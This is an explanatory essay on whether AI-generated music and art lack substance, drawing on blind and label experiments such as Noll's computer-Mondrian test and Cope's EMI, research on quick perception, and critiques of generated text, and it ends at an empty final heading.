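# Whether AI-generated music and art lack substance, and how people judge them at a glance

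## What does it mean to call generated art or music hollow?

Generative AI models turn a written prompt, often a sentence or less, into a finished picture or song. Their output now appears in playlists, sales charts and image searches. Many critics call it hollow or soulless, meaning that it is striking at first but offers nothing more on closer attention. Others answer that audiences cannot tell generated work from human work, and dislike it only once they know its source. The two sides often argue about different things, because "hollow" covers several different complaints.

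In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an act named Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country download sales, which takes only about 3,000 sales according to the music site Taste of Country. No singer called Breaking Rust exists. Reason's *A Hit Country Song Made by AI* (2026) cites a Billboard report that generative AI produced the song and the rest of its album. Taste of Country's reviewer found the gravelly voice "compelling" but began to notice flaws on repeat listens. To the reviewer, the lyrics resembled lines from inspirational posters, strung into something close to a story, with a narrator who has been through hell and never describes it. The reviewer called the song "generic", "soulless" and without "any kind of meaning". Reason's reviewer knew the same facts about the song and heard a decent, if clichéd, bluesy ballad.

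### Four complaints in one word

Part of the complaint, the difference claim, is that people can see or hear something that sets generated work apart from human work, even when nobody tells them which is which. MusicRadar's *The no. 1 country song in the US right now is AI-generated* makes this claim about "Walk My Walk", describing the voice as "a little too mannered", but then raises the possibility that this is wishful thinking. The doubt is fair, since the writer already knew the song was AI-generated. The evidence that bears on the difference claim comes from people who don't know whether the work they are judging was generated.

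The coherence claim is that the details of a generated work don't fit together when someone examines them. For example, a digital artist quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* said that in a generated picture of a ruined gate, the ornaments resembled nothing in particular and a row of arches trailed off. Testing this claim requires slow inspection by people who know what to look for, as well as human works for comparison, because those have flaws too. Some readers of the same blog insisted that the anatomy in a 1515 painting by Giovanni Girolamo Savoldo was so bad that a machine must have made it.

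The sameness claim is that generated works resemble one another and become tiresome over time, which no single work can establish. Powell (2026), in *Who Is AI Music For?*, grants that a listener in a coffee shop would probably not notice a generated song. But he objects that a request for ska punk produces competent, generic ska punk and never a particular band's take on it, so nobody will adopt the song as a favourite. To test the sameness claim, researchers need many outputs from many prompts, or the same audience over weeks. They also need a human baseline, since plenty of country songs by humans are generic.

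Another claim is that nobody meant anything by the work. Johnstone (2026), in *Saying You Listen To AI Music*, argues that it matters whether someone is on the other end even if the audience cannot tell, just as it matters whether an online sweetheart is a chatbot. A listening test cannot refute this, because the relevant facts are how the work was made and who decided what, and whether a work needs a maker is a philosophical question. Psychologists often set the matter aside for this reason. Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, study the product and leave out consciousness and intention, which they regard as questions about the process.

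Each claim could be true while the other three are false, as some invented cases show:

- **Difference only.** A songwriter writes her own words and melody and has a generator perform them in a voice with a faint metallic ring. Listeners spot the ring every time, though the song hangs together, resembles nobody else's, and carries what she meant.
- **Coherence only.** A man prompts an odd, personal picture in memory of his father. The window frames do not line up, but viewers cannot tell it from the work of a hurried human illustrator, whose window frames do not line up either.
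- **Sameness only.** Ten thousand people have a model set their own life stories to music. Every song passes for human and holds together, and all ten thousand build to the same chorus.
- **Intention only.** A script feeds random words to an image model overnight, and one of the results is beautiful, consistent, unlike anything else and indistinguishable from a painting.

In practice the claims affect one another. A hand with seven fingers, for example, is incoherent and also shows that the picture was generated. But the usual rebuttal, that people fail to pick out generated work in tests, answers only the difference claim. Powell and Johnstone both concede that point at the outset.

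### How a prompt becomes a picture or a song

Most leading image generators are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one in unusual detail, because the team published its data and code. They gathered 168 million images and had another AI model write a paragraph-long caption for each. During training, the software mixes a picture with random noise, and the network learns to estimate the direction towards the clean picture from the noisy version and the caption. To generate a new picture, a text encoder first converts the prompt into numbers. The network then starts from pure noise and moves it in small steps towards a picture that fits those numbers, using 250 steps in the experiments' standard setting. A decoder expands the compressed result into pixels.

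A short prompt leaves most of the picture undecided. Because models trained on long captions did worse on short prompts, Zeng and colleagues had a language model expand the prompt first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason from a basic prompt towards a planned image. People can also start from their own sketch and change the style or composition while keeping more of the details, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. How much a person decides therefore varies widely between generated pictures, so the intention claim is hard to apply to all of them.

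Song generators often plan a song before producing the audio. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an open system trained on 27 million samples. A language model first writes the tempo, key, length, structure and lyrics, and a diffusion model then turns this plan into sound. Other systems work more like predictive text, cutting audio into tiny coded fragments and predicting each fragment from the ones before it (Stewart, 2026, *How AI Music Works*). Most commercial services combine the two approaches in some way.

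Training of this kind works well for style and local detail because examples of both are plentiful. A photograph of a forest contains thousands of patches of bark and leaf but only one arrangement of the whole scene. Brushwork and colour recur throughout a painting and across other paintings captioned with the same style, just as the texture of a country singer's voice recurs throughout a song.

In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) studied how models learn artificial data with nested rules, like the grammar of a sentence. Models needed more training examples to learn rules that depended on a wider context. With a moderate amount of data, they produced output that was coherent only up to a certain scale. Experiments in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) confirmed the pattern in diffusion models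 trained on photographs and on web text.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains precisely how small image models produce new pictures. A network that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. Simple convolutional networks fall short of that objective because they compute each pixel from its surroundings. They assemble mosaics of small patches from different training pictures, with each patch consistent with its neighbours. For example, a perfect learner trained on one all-black picture and one all-white picture could return only those two, while one that works through windows three pixels square can produce a vast number of black-and-white patterns.

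The same limit produces characteristic errors. Kamb and Ganguli's networks, after training on pictures of clothes, drew trousers with three legs. Late in generation, each pixel depended on a window less than about five pixels wide, so one region could turn into a leg without any information about how many legs the picture already had. Their equations closely predicted individual outputs of the best simple networks, with a median r² (where 1 is a perfect match) between 0.94 and 0.96. For a network with attention, a mechanism that links distant parts of a picture, the figure fell to about 0.77, and many of the pictures showed more coherent objects. Current generators rely on attention and train on far more data, so the three-legged trousers are a poor guide to their output. But texture is probably still easier for them to get right than agreement between distant parts.

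Generated work is not necessarily derivative. Bianchi and colleagues accept that generators recombine features from their training data, but point out that human artists also draw on what they have seen and heard.

### How researchers test the claims

In a blind test, people judge works without knowing who or what made them. Many blind tests use a forced choice, in which people see or hear two works and must pick the generated one, or the one they prefer. Guessing gets half of such choices right on average, so the chance level is 50%. If 100 people guess, usually between 40 and 60 of them will be right.

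Small studies can easily find "no difference". If 11 of 20 listeners pick out the generated song, the result is consistent with guessing, but also with a true success rate of 75%. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, criticise researchers who use statistical tests designed to find a difference, often with few listeners, and then treat the failure to find one as success for the model. They add that passing such a test doesn't prove the music is good. A model trained on students' exercises might produce pieces that nobody can tell from the students' own, but both would be amateur work.

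Detection and preference can also come apart. Suppose 100 people look at two unlabelled landscapes, one generated and one painted by a person, and say which they prefer and which they think is generated. These invented numbers are one possible result:

| | Correctly identify the generated picture | Mistake the painting for the generated picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the generated picture | 30 | 40 | 70 |
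| Prefer the painting | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The detection score is 50%, which is chance level, yet 70 of the 100 people prefer the generated picture, far more than coin-tossing would be likely to give. Viewers are responding to a visible difference between the pictures without knowing what it is a sign of, and the detection score alone does not reveal this. The table also shows perceived authorship, the belief people form about a work's maker when nobody supplies a label. Of the 100 people, 60 (40 plus 20) think a human made the picture they prefer.

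The reverse can also happen. If a generated song has an obvious artifact (a flaw left by the generating process, such as a metallic voice), 95 of 100 listeners might identify it as generated even though their preferences split evenly.

Astral Codex Ten's test of late 2024 came out somewhat like the table. About 11,000 people classified 50 pictures as human or AI, with a median score of 60%, and the two pictures they most often named as favourites were both generated. The organiser had also thrown out submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands. This is curation, the selection of the best outputs before anyone else sees them, and it changes what a result means. A generator that produces one good picture in twenty can still fill a test with good pictures if somebody is patient enough. The score then describes the generator together with its curator, and the average output may be much worse.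 (The human side had its own curation, since the organiser chose prestigious works that had survived the test of time.)

It also matters what the generated work is compared with. Gong and colleagues report blind comparisons in which people's judgments placed their system between two versions of Suno, a commercial song generator. All the songs were generated, so the ranking can't show whether generated songs lack something that human songs have.

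Unlike in a blind test, researchers in a label experiment present the same work as "human-made" to some people or in some trials, and as "AI-generated" in others. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) observe in *Beauty Is Human* that this design is clean because only the belief about the work changes. However, it cannot show what people would have believed without a label. The label effect is the change in ratings caused by the label alone.

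The Inquirer's *My editors made me review the Anna Indiana song* (2023) describes a crude test of whether knowing a song is AI-generated changes how someone judges it. The newspaper's pop critic first heard the song without any background and found it "catchy enough" but "also mechanical". After his editors told him about its origin, he called it "inhuman and lame". The label may explain the change, but by then he had also seen the video, which he found creepier than the song. A proper experiment changes only the label and assigns it at random across many people.

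Researchers usually express the result as an effect size, most often Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average ratings divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual ratings. If people rate a song 4.6 out of 7 when they believe a human made it and 4.2 when they believe a machine did, with a spread of 1.6 points, d is 0.4 divided by 1.6, or 0.25. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a random person from the "human-made" group gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 57 times in 100. A study with thousands of participants can establish a shift of that size beyond reasonable doubt, but the shift is still a poor guide to what any one listener thinks of the song.

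## How did audiences judge machine-made pictures and music before today's generators?

People took blind tests of machine-made art decades before generative AI. The programs were simple enough for their makers to explain every step, which makes it easier to work out what audiences were responding to. In the 1960s A. Michael Noll, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, compared a computer plot with a painting by Piet Mondrian. From the 1980s the composer David Cope developed a program that wrote new pieces in the style of Bach, Chopin and others.

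### Noll's Mondrian experiment

Mondrian's *Composition With Lines* (1917) is a scatter of short black vertical and horizontal bars inside a circle with cropped edges. In *Human or Machine*, Noll (1966) observed that the bars seem random at first glance but show considerable planning on further study. His program instead placed bars at random within a circle, made each one vertical or horizontal with equal probability, and picked its length and width at random within fixed limits. Bars near the top were shorter, as in the painting. Noll adjusted the program by trial and error until the overall effect was reasonably similar to the painting's.

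Photographs of the two pictures differed in quality, which could have given the answer away, so Noll photocopied both. He showed the copies to 100 people, 98 of whom worked at Bell Labs. They said which picture they preferred and which one they thought the computer had made, and wrote down their reasons.

Only 28 of the 100 identified the computer picture. If all of them had been guessing, a score that low would turn up less than once in 50,000 experiments. So they could see a difference between the pictures, but most of them drew the wrong conclusion from it. Their written reasons suggest why. The clerks, typists and secretaries in particular associated randomness with human creativity and expected a computer to be orderly, and the Mondrian was the more orderly picture. Only 4 of these 31 people chose correctly, against 24 of the 69 technical staff, who in Noll's view paid less attention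 to the randomness and came closer to guessing. (The test statistic he printed for this gap, 149.8, is impossible with 100 people. Recalculating it from his counts gives about 4.05, just past the usual threshold for significance.)

The evidence that viewers preferred the computer picture is weaker than its fame suggests. Noll called the 59 to 41 split statistically significant, but that is true only if he had been looking for a preference in that one direction. If viewers had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 9 times in 100. Of the 34 people who said they liked abstract art, 26 chose the computer picture, while the other 66 people split evenly. Noll suggested that people who liked abstract art were more used to randomness. Viewers described the computer picture as "neater", more "varied", "imaginative" and "soothing", and one found golden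 rectangles in it, although random numbers determined where the bars went.

Noll did not print a table relating the two answers, but only one set of counts fits his totals and the test statistic he reported:

| | Correctly identify the computer picture | Mistake the Mondrian for the computer picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the computer picture | 15 | 44 | 59 |
| Prefer the Mondrian | 13 | 28 | 41 |
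| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Of the people who correctly identified the computer picture, 54% preferred it, compared with 61% of those who thought it was the Mondrian, a gap that chance could easily explain. Who or what people thought had made a picture therefore had little visible connection with whether they liked it, at least among employees of a technology laboratory in the 1960s. Noll expected that artists, or people from a less technological environment, might have answered differently.

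Noll also tested whether knowing about the computer changed people's preferences. Half the participants stated their preference first. The other half first read that a computer had made one of the pictures and had to say which. Both halves preferred the computer picture equally often, and Noll concluded that knowing had not biased them. But nobody told them which picture was the computer's, so the experiment did not test the effect of a label. Most guessed wrong, so a prejudice against computers would mainly have lowered preference for the Mondrian. With 50 people in each half, the test could also have missed a shift of 10 or even 15 percentage points.

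Noll argued that the result raised some doubts about whether an artist's emotions matter to what a work communicates. By his account, Mondrian's verticals and horizontals stood for masculine and feminine, and for the sea, sky and stars, while the program was not designed to express anything. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one painting and one computer plot. Noll acknowledged that the photocopies did not convey the size of the canvas or the handling of the paint. The computer picture also reused Mondrian's circle, his vertical and horizontal directions, and his shortened bars at the top, so people who preferred it were partly preferring Mondrian's own ideas.

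The plot also contained a good deal of Noll's own work. He wrote that humans had conceived both patterns and that the computer was only a medium. Schubbach, in *AI and Art*, argues that the question "human or machine" made sense only once a large amount of human work was no longer visible. The plot was also not typical computer output, since it won first prize in a contest run by the magazine *Computers and Automation* in August 1965, according to History of Information's *Michael Noll's "Human or Machine"*.

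### How EMI recombined a composer's scores

In the early 1980s Cope, who taught at the University of California at Santa Cruz, was commissioned to write an opera but could not write it. Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, recounts that Cope put the job off by writing a program to produce music in his own style, so that he could react against the results. The program became Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. In the output, Cope noticed habits he had never seen in his own music, including passages that sounded like the composer György Ligeti, and he changed his style to hide them. He then gave the program scores by Bach and other composers to understand what style was.

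Cope, in *Recombinant Music*, traces the idea back to the musical dice games of Haydn and Mozart, pieces that players could reassemble in many different ways without spoiling the music. EMI did something similar with a composer's existing works, looking for recurring structures and reusing them in new arrangements. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Sounds Like Bach*, boils the method down to "chop up" and "reassemble", with two main constraints on the reassembly:

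- **Local flow.** Each voice, or melodic line, has to move from one fragment to the next much as the voices do in the original pieces.
- **Global position.** Each fragment has to appear at a point in the new piece similar to its place in the old one.

Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which neighbouring pieces must interlock (the local rule) and the picture must also make sense (the global rule). For example, the final bars of one mazurka might follow smoothly from the opening phrase of another. The local rule would allow that join, but the global rule would block it, because the piece would end as soon as it had begun. The simple image networks that Kamb and Ganguli analysed in effect followed only the local rule.

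EMI produced scores, which a person or machine then had to play. Cope could not get a human performer for the first album, *Bach by Design*, so he used a Disklavier, a piano that plays itself. The first three reviews were negative because the music sounded stiff, and Cope was upset that the reviewers had written mostly about the performance. His next album used human musicians and received better reviews. The albums contained different pieces, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of what critics heard as lifeless came from the playing.

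### The Oregon concert and Hofstadter's other votes

The best-known test of EMI took place at the University of Oregon in October 1997 (Vogt, Murray and Tong). Hofstadter organised it as a musical Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The pianist Winifred Kerner performed three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach, one by EMI and one by Steve Larson, a music professor at the university. The audience had to work out which was which. According to Garcia, they picked EMI's piece as the real Bach and Larson's as the computer's. Larson, who loved Bach's music, called it "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people.

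Having one pianist play everything was good design because it removed the stiffness that had given the Disklavier recordings a bad reputation. Listeners heard something in the piece by Larson, a human composer, that they took for a sign of a machine, much as Noll's viewers had done with the Mondrian.

The concert is weak evidence, though. Garcia reports neither the size of the audience nor the size of the majority. There are six ways to match three pieces to three makers, so an audience with no idea would settle on this one about one time in six. A larger audience would not have helped much, because everyone heard the same single piece by each composer. The vote could show that this EMI piece sounded more like Bach to this audience than Larson's piece did, but not how EMI's music would usually fare.

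Hofstadter ran similar votes at many of his lectures, usually with less dramatic results. He played a handful of short two-voice pieces, told the audience that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI, and asked which were which. About two-thirds usually recognised the genuine Bach, and those who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure, 66%, for listeners who picked one song from a closely matched human and AI pair.

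Even experts mistook machine-made music for a human composer's. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, Hofstadter played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI, and by his account nearly all the composition and theory faculty took EMI's for the Chopin. Kala Pierson, a student who had made the same mistake, described "a collective gasp" when he gave the answer, and was delighted to see so many theorists and composers lose their complacency. But each listener made only one choice between two pieces, so an untypical Chopin mazurka or an unusually good EMI one could have misled the whole room.

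Someone also had to choose the pieces that audiences voted on. Cope put 5,000 of EMI's Bach-style chorales on his website, and a recital needs only one piece.

### Hofstadter's dilemma

In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter dismissed the idea that a cheap music box might soon produce new Chopin or Bach as "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". In the spring of 1995, he came across an EMI mazurka in one of Cope's books. He had played Chopin's 50 or 60 mazurkas dozens of times and was sure that nobody could fool him. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he describes playing the piece at least three times, with growing confusion. He noticed a few small glitches and might not have accepted it as a lost work by Chopin, but he would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it. He found it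 slightly nostalgic and "not emotionally empty", and it did not seem plagiarised.

Hofstadter's reaction is only one listener's response to one piece, but it bears more directly on whether the music is hollow than the audience votes do. His audiences had to say which piece was genuine, and a mazurka could pass for Chopin without moving anyone. Hofstadter was judging whether the music expressed anything. The piece held up as he kept going back to it, even though he knew from the start that a program had written it and had good reason to want it to fail.

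In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter sets out three conclusions that he feared EMI might force on him:

- **Chopin is shallower than he had thought.** Chopin might have been a fluent artisan and not the deeply feeling artist whom Hofstadter believed he knew through the music.
- **Music is shallower than he had thought.** The same would then apply to every great composer.
- **The human mind is shallower than he had thought.** A few chips that know nothing of living or dying could produce art as powerful as anything people have made.

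He was troubled by how simple this machine was, not by the idea that people might themselves be machines, which he had long believed. He had always taken music as "direct soul-to-soul messages", but this music apparently had nobody sending it.

A less gloomy explanation is that EMI's depth came from the composers whose work it rearranged, since every fragment came from a person who had felt and chosen something. Hofstadter took some comfort from this. In remarks to the *New York Times* that Garcia quotes, he said that EMI "doesn't generate style on its own" and depends on imitating earlier composers. But it was not much comfort, because if someone can cut up Chopin's mazurkas, rearrange the pieces and still move a lifelong admirer, then much of the feeling must lie in short stretches of music and in the way they join. Music would then consist largely of what jazz players call riffs, which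 brings back the second fear.

The program's borrowing is a better answer to the third. The program was far simpler than a brain, but it started from scores that brains had written, and Cope had spent years working out the rules for combining them. A record player is also much simpler than a pianist, yet nobody who is moved by a recording concludes that pianists are shallow. The comparison is imperfect, because EMI's pieces were new and a record's are not. But it shows why a machine's complexity is a poor measure of what went into the music.

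Hofstadter also wondered whether listeners supply some of the depth themselves. People who have heard a lot of Chopin learn to associate certain gestures with him, and may respond to those gestures wherever they hear them. He asked how far such listeners are being fooled, and whether anyone can separate the shallow features of a style from the deep ones. A quarter of a century after *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he wrote that he still had no clear answer.

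His fear about Chopin was also conditional. He would have to think less of Chopin if EMI could produce "piece after piece" that moved him as Chopin's music did. The mazurka that shook him was one that Cope had chosen to print.

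## What can people judge in a glance, and why might that favour generated work?

Hofstadter asked whether anyone can separate the shallow features of a style from the deep ones. Psychologists have studied a related question by limiting how long people spend with a work and testing which judgments they can still make. People can still make many judgments, mostly about qualities that AI generators reproduce well.

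### Paintings in a fraction of a second

Locher's *The aesthetic experience with visual art "at first glance"* divides looking at a painting into two stages. The viewer first takes in the gist, an overall impression of subject, arrangement, style and mood, along with some feeling about the picture. If the gist seems interesting enough, the viewer explores the picture part by part. In one experiment behind this account, adults with no art training saw eight paintings by famous artists for 100 milliseconds each, too briefly to move their eyes to a second spot. Their written reactions overwhelmingly concerned overall structure and meaning.

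People take in a painting's subject before its style. In an experiment summarised by the British Psychological Society, people judged how similar paintings were. When they saw the paintings for 10 milliseconds, a shared subject affected their answers but a shared style did not. Style began to affect their answers at 50 milliseconds, and its influence kept growing with longer exposures, while the influence of the subject stopped growing.

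People also recognise order very quickly. *Gist Perception of Image Composition in Abstract Artworks* reports ratings of abstract works and of shuffled versions of them. After 50 milliseconds, people's ratings of order and harmony already followed much the same pattern as ratings after three seconds. Ratings of how interesting the images were varied more, and ratings of how pleasing they were were not consistent. Beauty may be quicker to judge when the pictures differ more from one another. With 54 paintings in a wide range of styles, people formed consistent impressions of beauty from very brief glances, though they needed longer to decide whether a painting was impressive.

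According to *The gist of beauty* (2017), people get the gist of a scene mainly from coarse information, the broad patches of light and dark that remain in a blurred photograph. A hand with seven fingers still looks like a hand when it is blurred.

Over the next second or two, the eyes visit only a few places. In *AVAtt*, Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 152 people, nearly all of them art novices, as they looked freely at paintings from a set of 283. Each pause of the eyes typically lasted about a third of a second. Where a painting contained faces, people typically first looked at one after 0.39 seconds, and faces drew 20% of the pauses while covering 5% of the picture. The map of where people looked in the first 1.75 seconds was very similar to the map for the full five seconds, with a correlation of 0.9, though this figure is inflated because the early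 looks count towards both maps. In a one-second look, then, a viewer sees about three spots sharply and may miss a flaw such as a window frame that doesn't line up.

Warwick, Beresford and colleagues (2025), in *Using fixed and mobile eye tracking to understand how visitors view art*, tracked the gaze of 125 volunteers walking around the Bowes Museum in northern England. According to the early findings, some did not remember certain major works on display. Bad lighting and high hanging made some works hard to see, but even human masterpieces evidently don't always get more than a glance.

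### Music in less than a beat

In *Scanning the Dial*, Gjerdingen and Perrott (2008) played people excerpts of commercial recordings and asked them to choose among ten genres. Listeners beat chance with clips of a quarter of a second, which is half a beat at 120 beats per minute, a common tempo for pop. At that length, they chose the same label as they did for a three-second clip 44% of the time, according to Huovinen and Rinne (2024) in *Brief Exposure to Notated Scores*. Random choices from ten labels would match about 10% of the time.

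The psychologist Carol Krumhansl played students short clips from 28 popular songs released between the 1960s and the 2000s. The Association for Psychological Science's *Song Recognition* reports that students named both the artist and the song more than a quarter of the time from 400-millisecond clips. Even when they could not identify a song from a 300-millisecond clip, they could often say something accurate about its style, emotional content and decade.

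A clip of that length contains a note or two, so listeners can hardly be following the tune. After reviewing earlier experiments, Layman and Dowling (2018) conclude in *Did You Hear the Vocalist* that people relied largely on timbre, the characteristic sound of a voice or instrument. In their own experiment, students heard four clips in quick succession and said whether any contained a singer. The students scored well above chance even when each clip lasted a tenth of a second.

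People recognise the mood of music almost as fast. In *The Time Course of Emotional Responses to Music*, Bigand, Filipic and Lalitte had people group 27 excerpts by the emotions they expressed. The groupings were much the same whether the excerpts lasted about 25 seconds or were as short as one second.

Listeners also decide quickly how much they like a piece of music. Belfi, Kasdan and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Timing of Musical Aesthetic Judgments*, collected ratings of clips lasting from 250 milliseconds to ten seconds. Listeners' judgments agreed with their judgments of the longer excerpt within 750 milliseconds for classical music and jazz, and within 500 for electronic music. In a larger experiment at New York University, about 650 people rated whole songs and excerpts of five, ten or fifteen seconds. Five seconds was generally enough for them to know whether they liked a song, according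 to Medical Xpress (2023).

Trained musicians can also recognise a style almost instantly from a score. Huovinen and Rinne showed 25 pianists nine excerpts from scores by Bach, Beethoven and Chopin for half a second each. In 49% of the responses, the pianist named the right period or composer. Right answers about the period came sooner than wrong ones, which Huovinen and Rinne take as a sign of intuition rather than step-by-step analysis, though easy excerpts would also produce quick, correct answers. So it is not surprising that a mazurka with Chopin's habits on its surface can sound like Chopin before anyone has followed how it develops.

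All these experiments used human work, but they differ in how much of the work a brief exposure can reveal. Huovinen and Rinne point out that one second of listening exposes a person to exactly one second of music, whereas one second with a score can expose them to much more. Similarly, a glance at a painting takes in the rough layout of the whole canvas, while a short clip of a song leaves out almost everything about how it develops.

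### Why typical forms please quickly

Psychologists explain part of this quick liking by processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes in a work. On this theory, ease feels mildly pleasant, and people credit that feeling to the work. Symmetry and clear outlines make a form easier to pick out. Typical forms are also easy to take in because they share many features with examples in memory. Most people, for instance, recognise a sailing boat faster from the side than from directly above. Repetition has a similar effect, and people often like a tune better after hearing it a few times. Leder and Nadal (2014) recount in *Ten years of a model* that researchers were studying both typicality and familiarity in art by 2001.

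Generated work probably benefits from fluency. Given the prompt "a cottage at dusk", a model that has learned which pictures go with which captions will tend to produce lit windows, a winding path and a pink sky, which viewers can recognise easily. But many human painters sell similar pictures, and fluency favours typical work whoever made it. It gives generated work an edge only if that work is more typical than the human work it competes with.

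How easy a work is to process also depends on the viewer. Noll's participants did not prefer the more orderly picture, although a simple version of the theory predicts that they would, perhaps because those who liked abstract art were used to randomness. People also don't always keep liking what is easy to process. Few adults play nursery rhymes for their own pleasure, for example, even though these are some of the easiest music to follow.

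### Babbling and skimming

The economist Robin Hanson argued in a blog post, "Better Babblers", that much human talk depends on "low order correlations". Speakers know which words tend to go together and which combinations sound good, without grasping the deeper structure of the subject. Hanson noticed this when grading exams, where most students got a question wrong if the correct answer differed from the one these associations suggested.

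Suppose, for example, that an economics question says frost has destroyed half the coffee crop and the price has doubled, and asks whether people end up buying more coffee or less. A student who has learned that high prices go with high production may answer "more", but one who understands the mechanism will see that the price rose because there was less coffee to sell, so people must end up buying less.

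Hanson called talk that depends mostly on such correlations "babbling". He did not think it meaningless, and accepted that good babbling can comfort or excite people. He extended the idea to music only in passing, in the bracketed words "or music, etc."

Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had recently announced. The samples OpenAI chose seemed completely normal when she skimmed them, but stopped making sense when she read with focus.

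One generated sample imitated a press release about the discovery of unicorns. In it, a scientist names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, and the next sentence describes them as four-horned. Someone skimming the text sees mentions of a scientist, a classical name and a distinctive feature, all of which belong in a press release about a new species. A careful reader notices that Ovid has nothing to do with a horn and that the number of horns has changed from one to four. Later, the text suggests that unicorns may have arisen when a human met a unicorn, which requires a unicorn to exist already. Each phrase fits the ones around it, but the facts change from sentence to sentence. Kamb and Ganguli's three-legged trousers have a similar fault.

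Constantin also noticed her own attention drifting. A sample about Spanish history, which interested her, struck her as obviously absurd, while one about video games, which bored her, seemed fine. Some of her acquaintances could not find anything wrong in the samples even when she asked them to look. These are anecdotes, she knew that a machine had written the text, and one commenter replied that GPT-2 seemed obviously incoherent. Still, her account fits the perception experiments well, because people recognise style and subject quickly but need effort to check whether the parts agree.

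When critics apply this reasoning to art, the full argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In a quick look or listen, people respond mainly to features that usually occur together, such as a vocal tone and a genre.
2. Generative models learn these combinations very well, because their training data contain so many examples.
3. Generated work therefore makes a good first impression.
4. The substance of a work lies in deeper structure, which people notice only with sustained attention.
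5. Generative models handle deeper structure badly, so sustained attention leads to disappointment.

The clip experiments support the claim about quick responses for music. The claim is less certain for pictures. Viewers take in a picture's overall arrangement within 50 milliseconds, so they could notice at first glance if a generator can't handle composition. The claims about substance and the models' weakness are based mainly on text, and they may not apply to art.

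### Can a melody contradict itself?

Constantin could point to definite errors because sentences can be true or false. If the unicorns have one horn in one line and four in the next, at least one line is false, regardless of the reader's taste. A melody can't be false in this way, so if a tune in C major stops on F sharp, one listener may hear a mistake and another a joke, and no fact about the world can settle which of them is right.

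Music has structure beyond the relations between neighbouring notes. Zuidema, Hupkes and colleagues (2019), in *Formal models of Structure Building in Music, Language and Animal Song*, treat music and language as forms of communication in sound with remarkable structural complexity. A verse can build towards a chorus, and a piece can leave its home key and return to it. A program that handled such structure badly would produce music that wandered, which is a real fault but a matter of degree.

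It is unclear how much of this structure listeners need. If Hanson is right that some music is babbling, EMI's mazurka is a good candidate, since the program did not understand the fragments it joined. Yet Hofstadter was not disappointed when he played the piece with sustained attention.

Pictures that depict something are closer to sentences because they can be inconsistent. A shadow can fall towards the lamp, or a staircase can end at a wall. This counts against a picture only if it is meant to show a consistent scene. Escher drew impossible staircases on purpose, and a Cubist portrait may deliberately put both eyes on one side of the nose. An abstract canvas doesn't show a scene, so it can't be inconsistent in this way.

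Constantin's method applies directly to song lyrics, since they are text. But Taste of Country's reviewer complained that the narrator of "Walk My Walk" had been through hell and never described it, not that the song contradicted itself. That flaw is closer to what Hanson calls babbling, in which the right words keep appearing together without meaning anything specific.

Constantin made an exception for some poetry. She suspected that GPT-2 could already match its "lyrical" or "free-associational" side, and thought the model's continuations of *Howl* read a lot like Allen Ginsberg, although they implied different beliefs about the world. If a poem works largely through mood and association, a machine that gets the associations right gives readers much of what they wanted from it. The same may be true of a film score or a pattern on a curtain, so the substance of art does not always lie in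 deeper structure.

### What remains now that the errors are gone

Current language models no longer make the errors that Constantin listed. They can keep the number of horns consistent through texts far longer than a press release, and mathematicians use them to help prove new theorems, where one contradiction can ruin the result. Systems that learn from patterns in text therefore don't all fail as GPT-2 did. Picture and song generators are partly different systems, so how well they handle long-range structure needs to be tested separately, but GPT-2's errors don't show that they must lack substance.

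Constantin's point about audiences holds up better. Even before generators existed, a good first impression was weak evidence of depth. She describes interviewing job applicants who all seemed bright, though most could not solve a simple maths problem. Focused reading no longer turns up the old contradictions in generated text either, so a text can be consistent throughout and still be generic. A reader who finds such a text empty cannot point to an error like the four-horned unicorn, and has to object instead that it is too much like other texts, or that nobody meant it.

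Selection can also make generated work seem worse on a longer look, even if the models are exactly as good at depth as at surface. Suppose someone generates 20 pictures and keeps the one that looks best at a glance. If first impressions follow a bell curve, that picture will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean at first. If first and later impressions have a correlation of 0.7, it will on average score only about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean on a longer look (0.7 times 1.9). The score drops because the person chose the picture for its first impression.

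A human painting that someone picks from a page of thumbnails would lose appeal for the same reason. Generated work may lose more because people can produce another 20 candidates with almost no effort. The drop could be small for songs, since people in the New York experiment generally knew after five seconds whether they liked a song. Measuring any extra drop for generated work requires experiments that vary the viewing time for both generated and human pictures and select both in the same way.

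## Does generated work fall apart when people look or listen closely?

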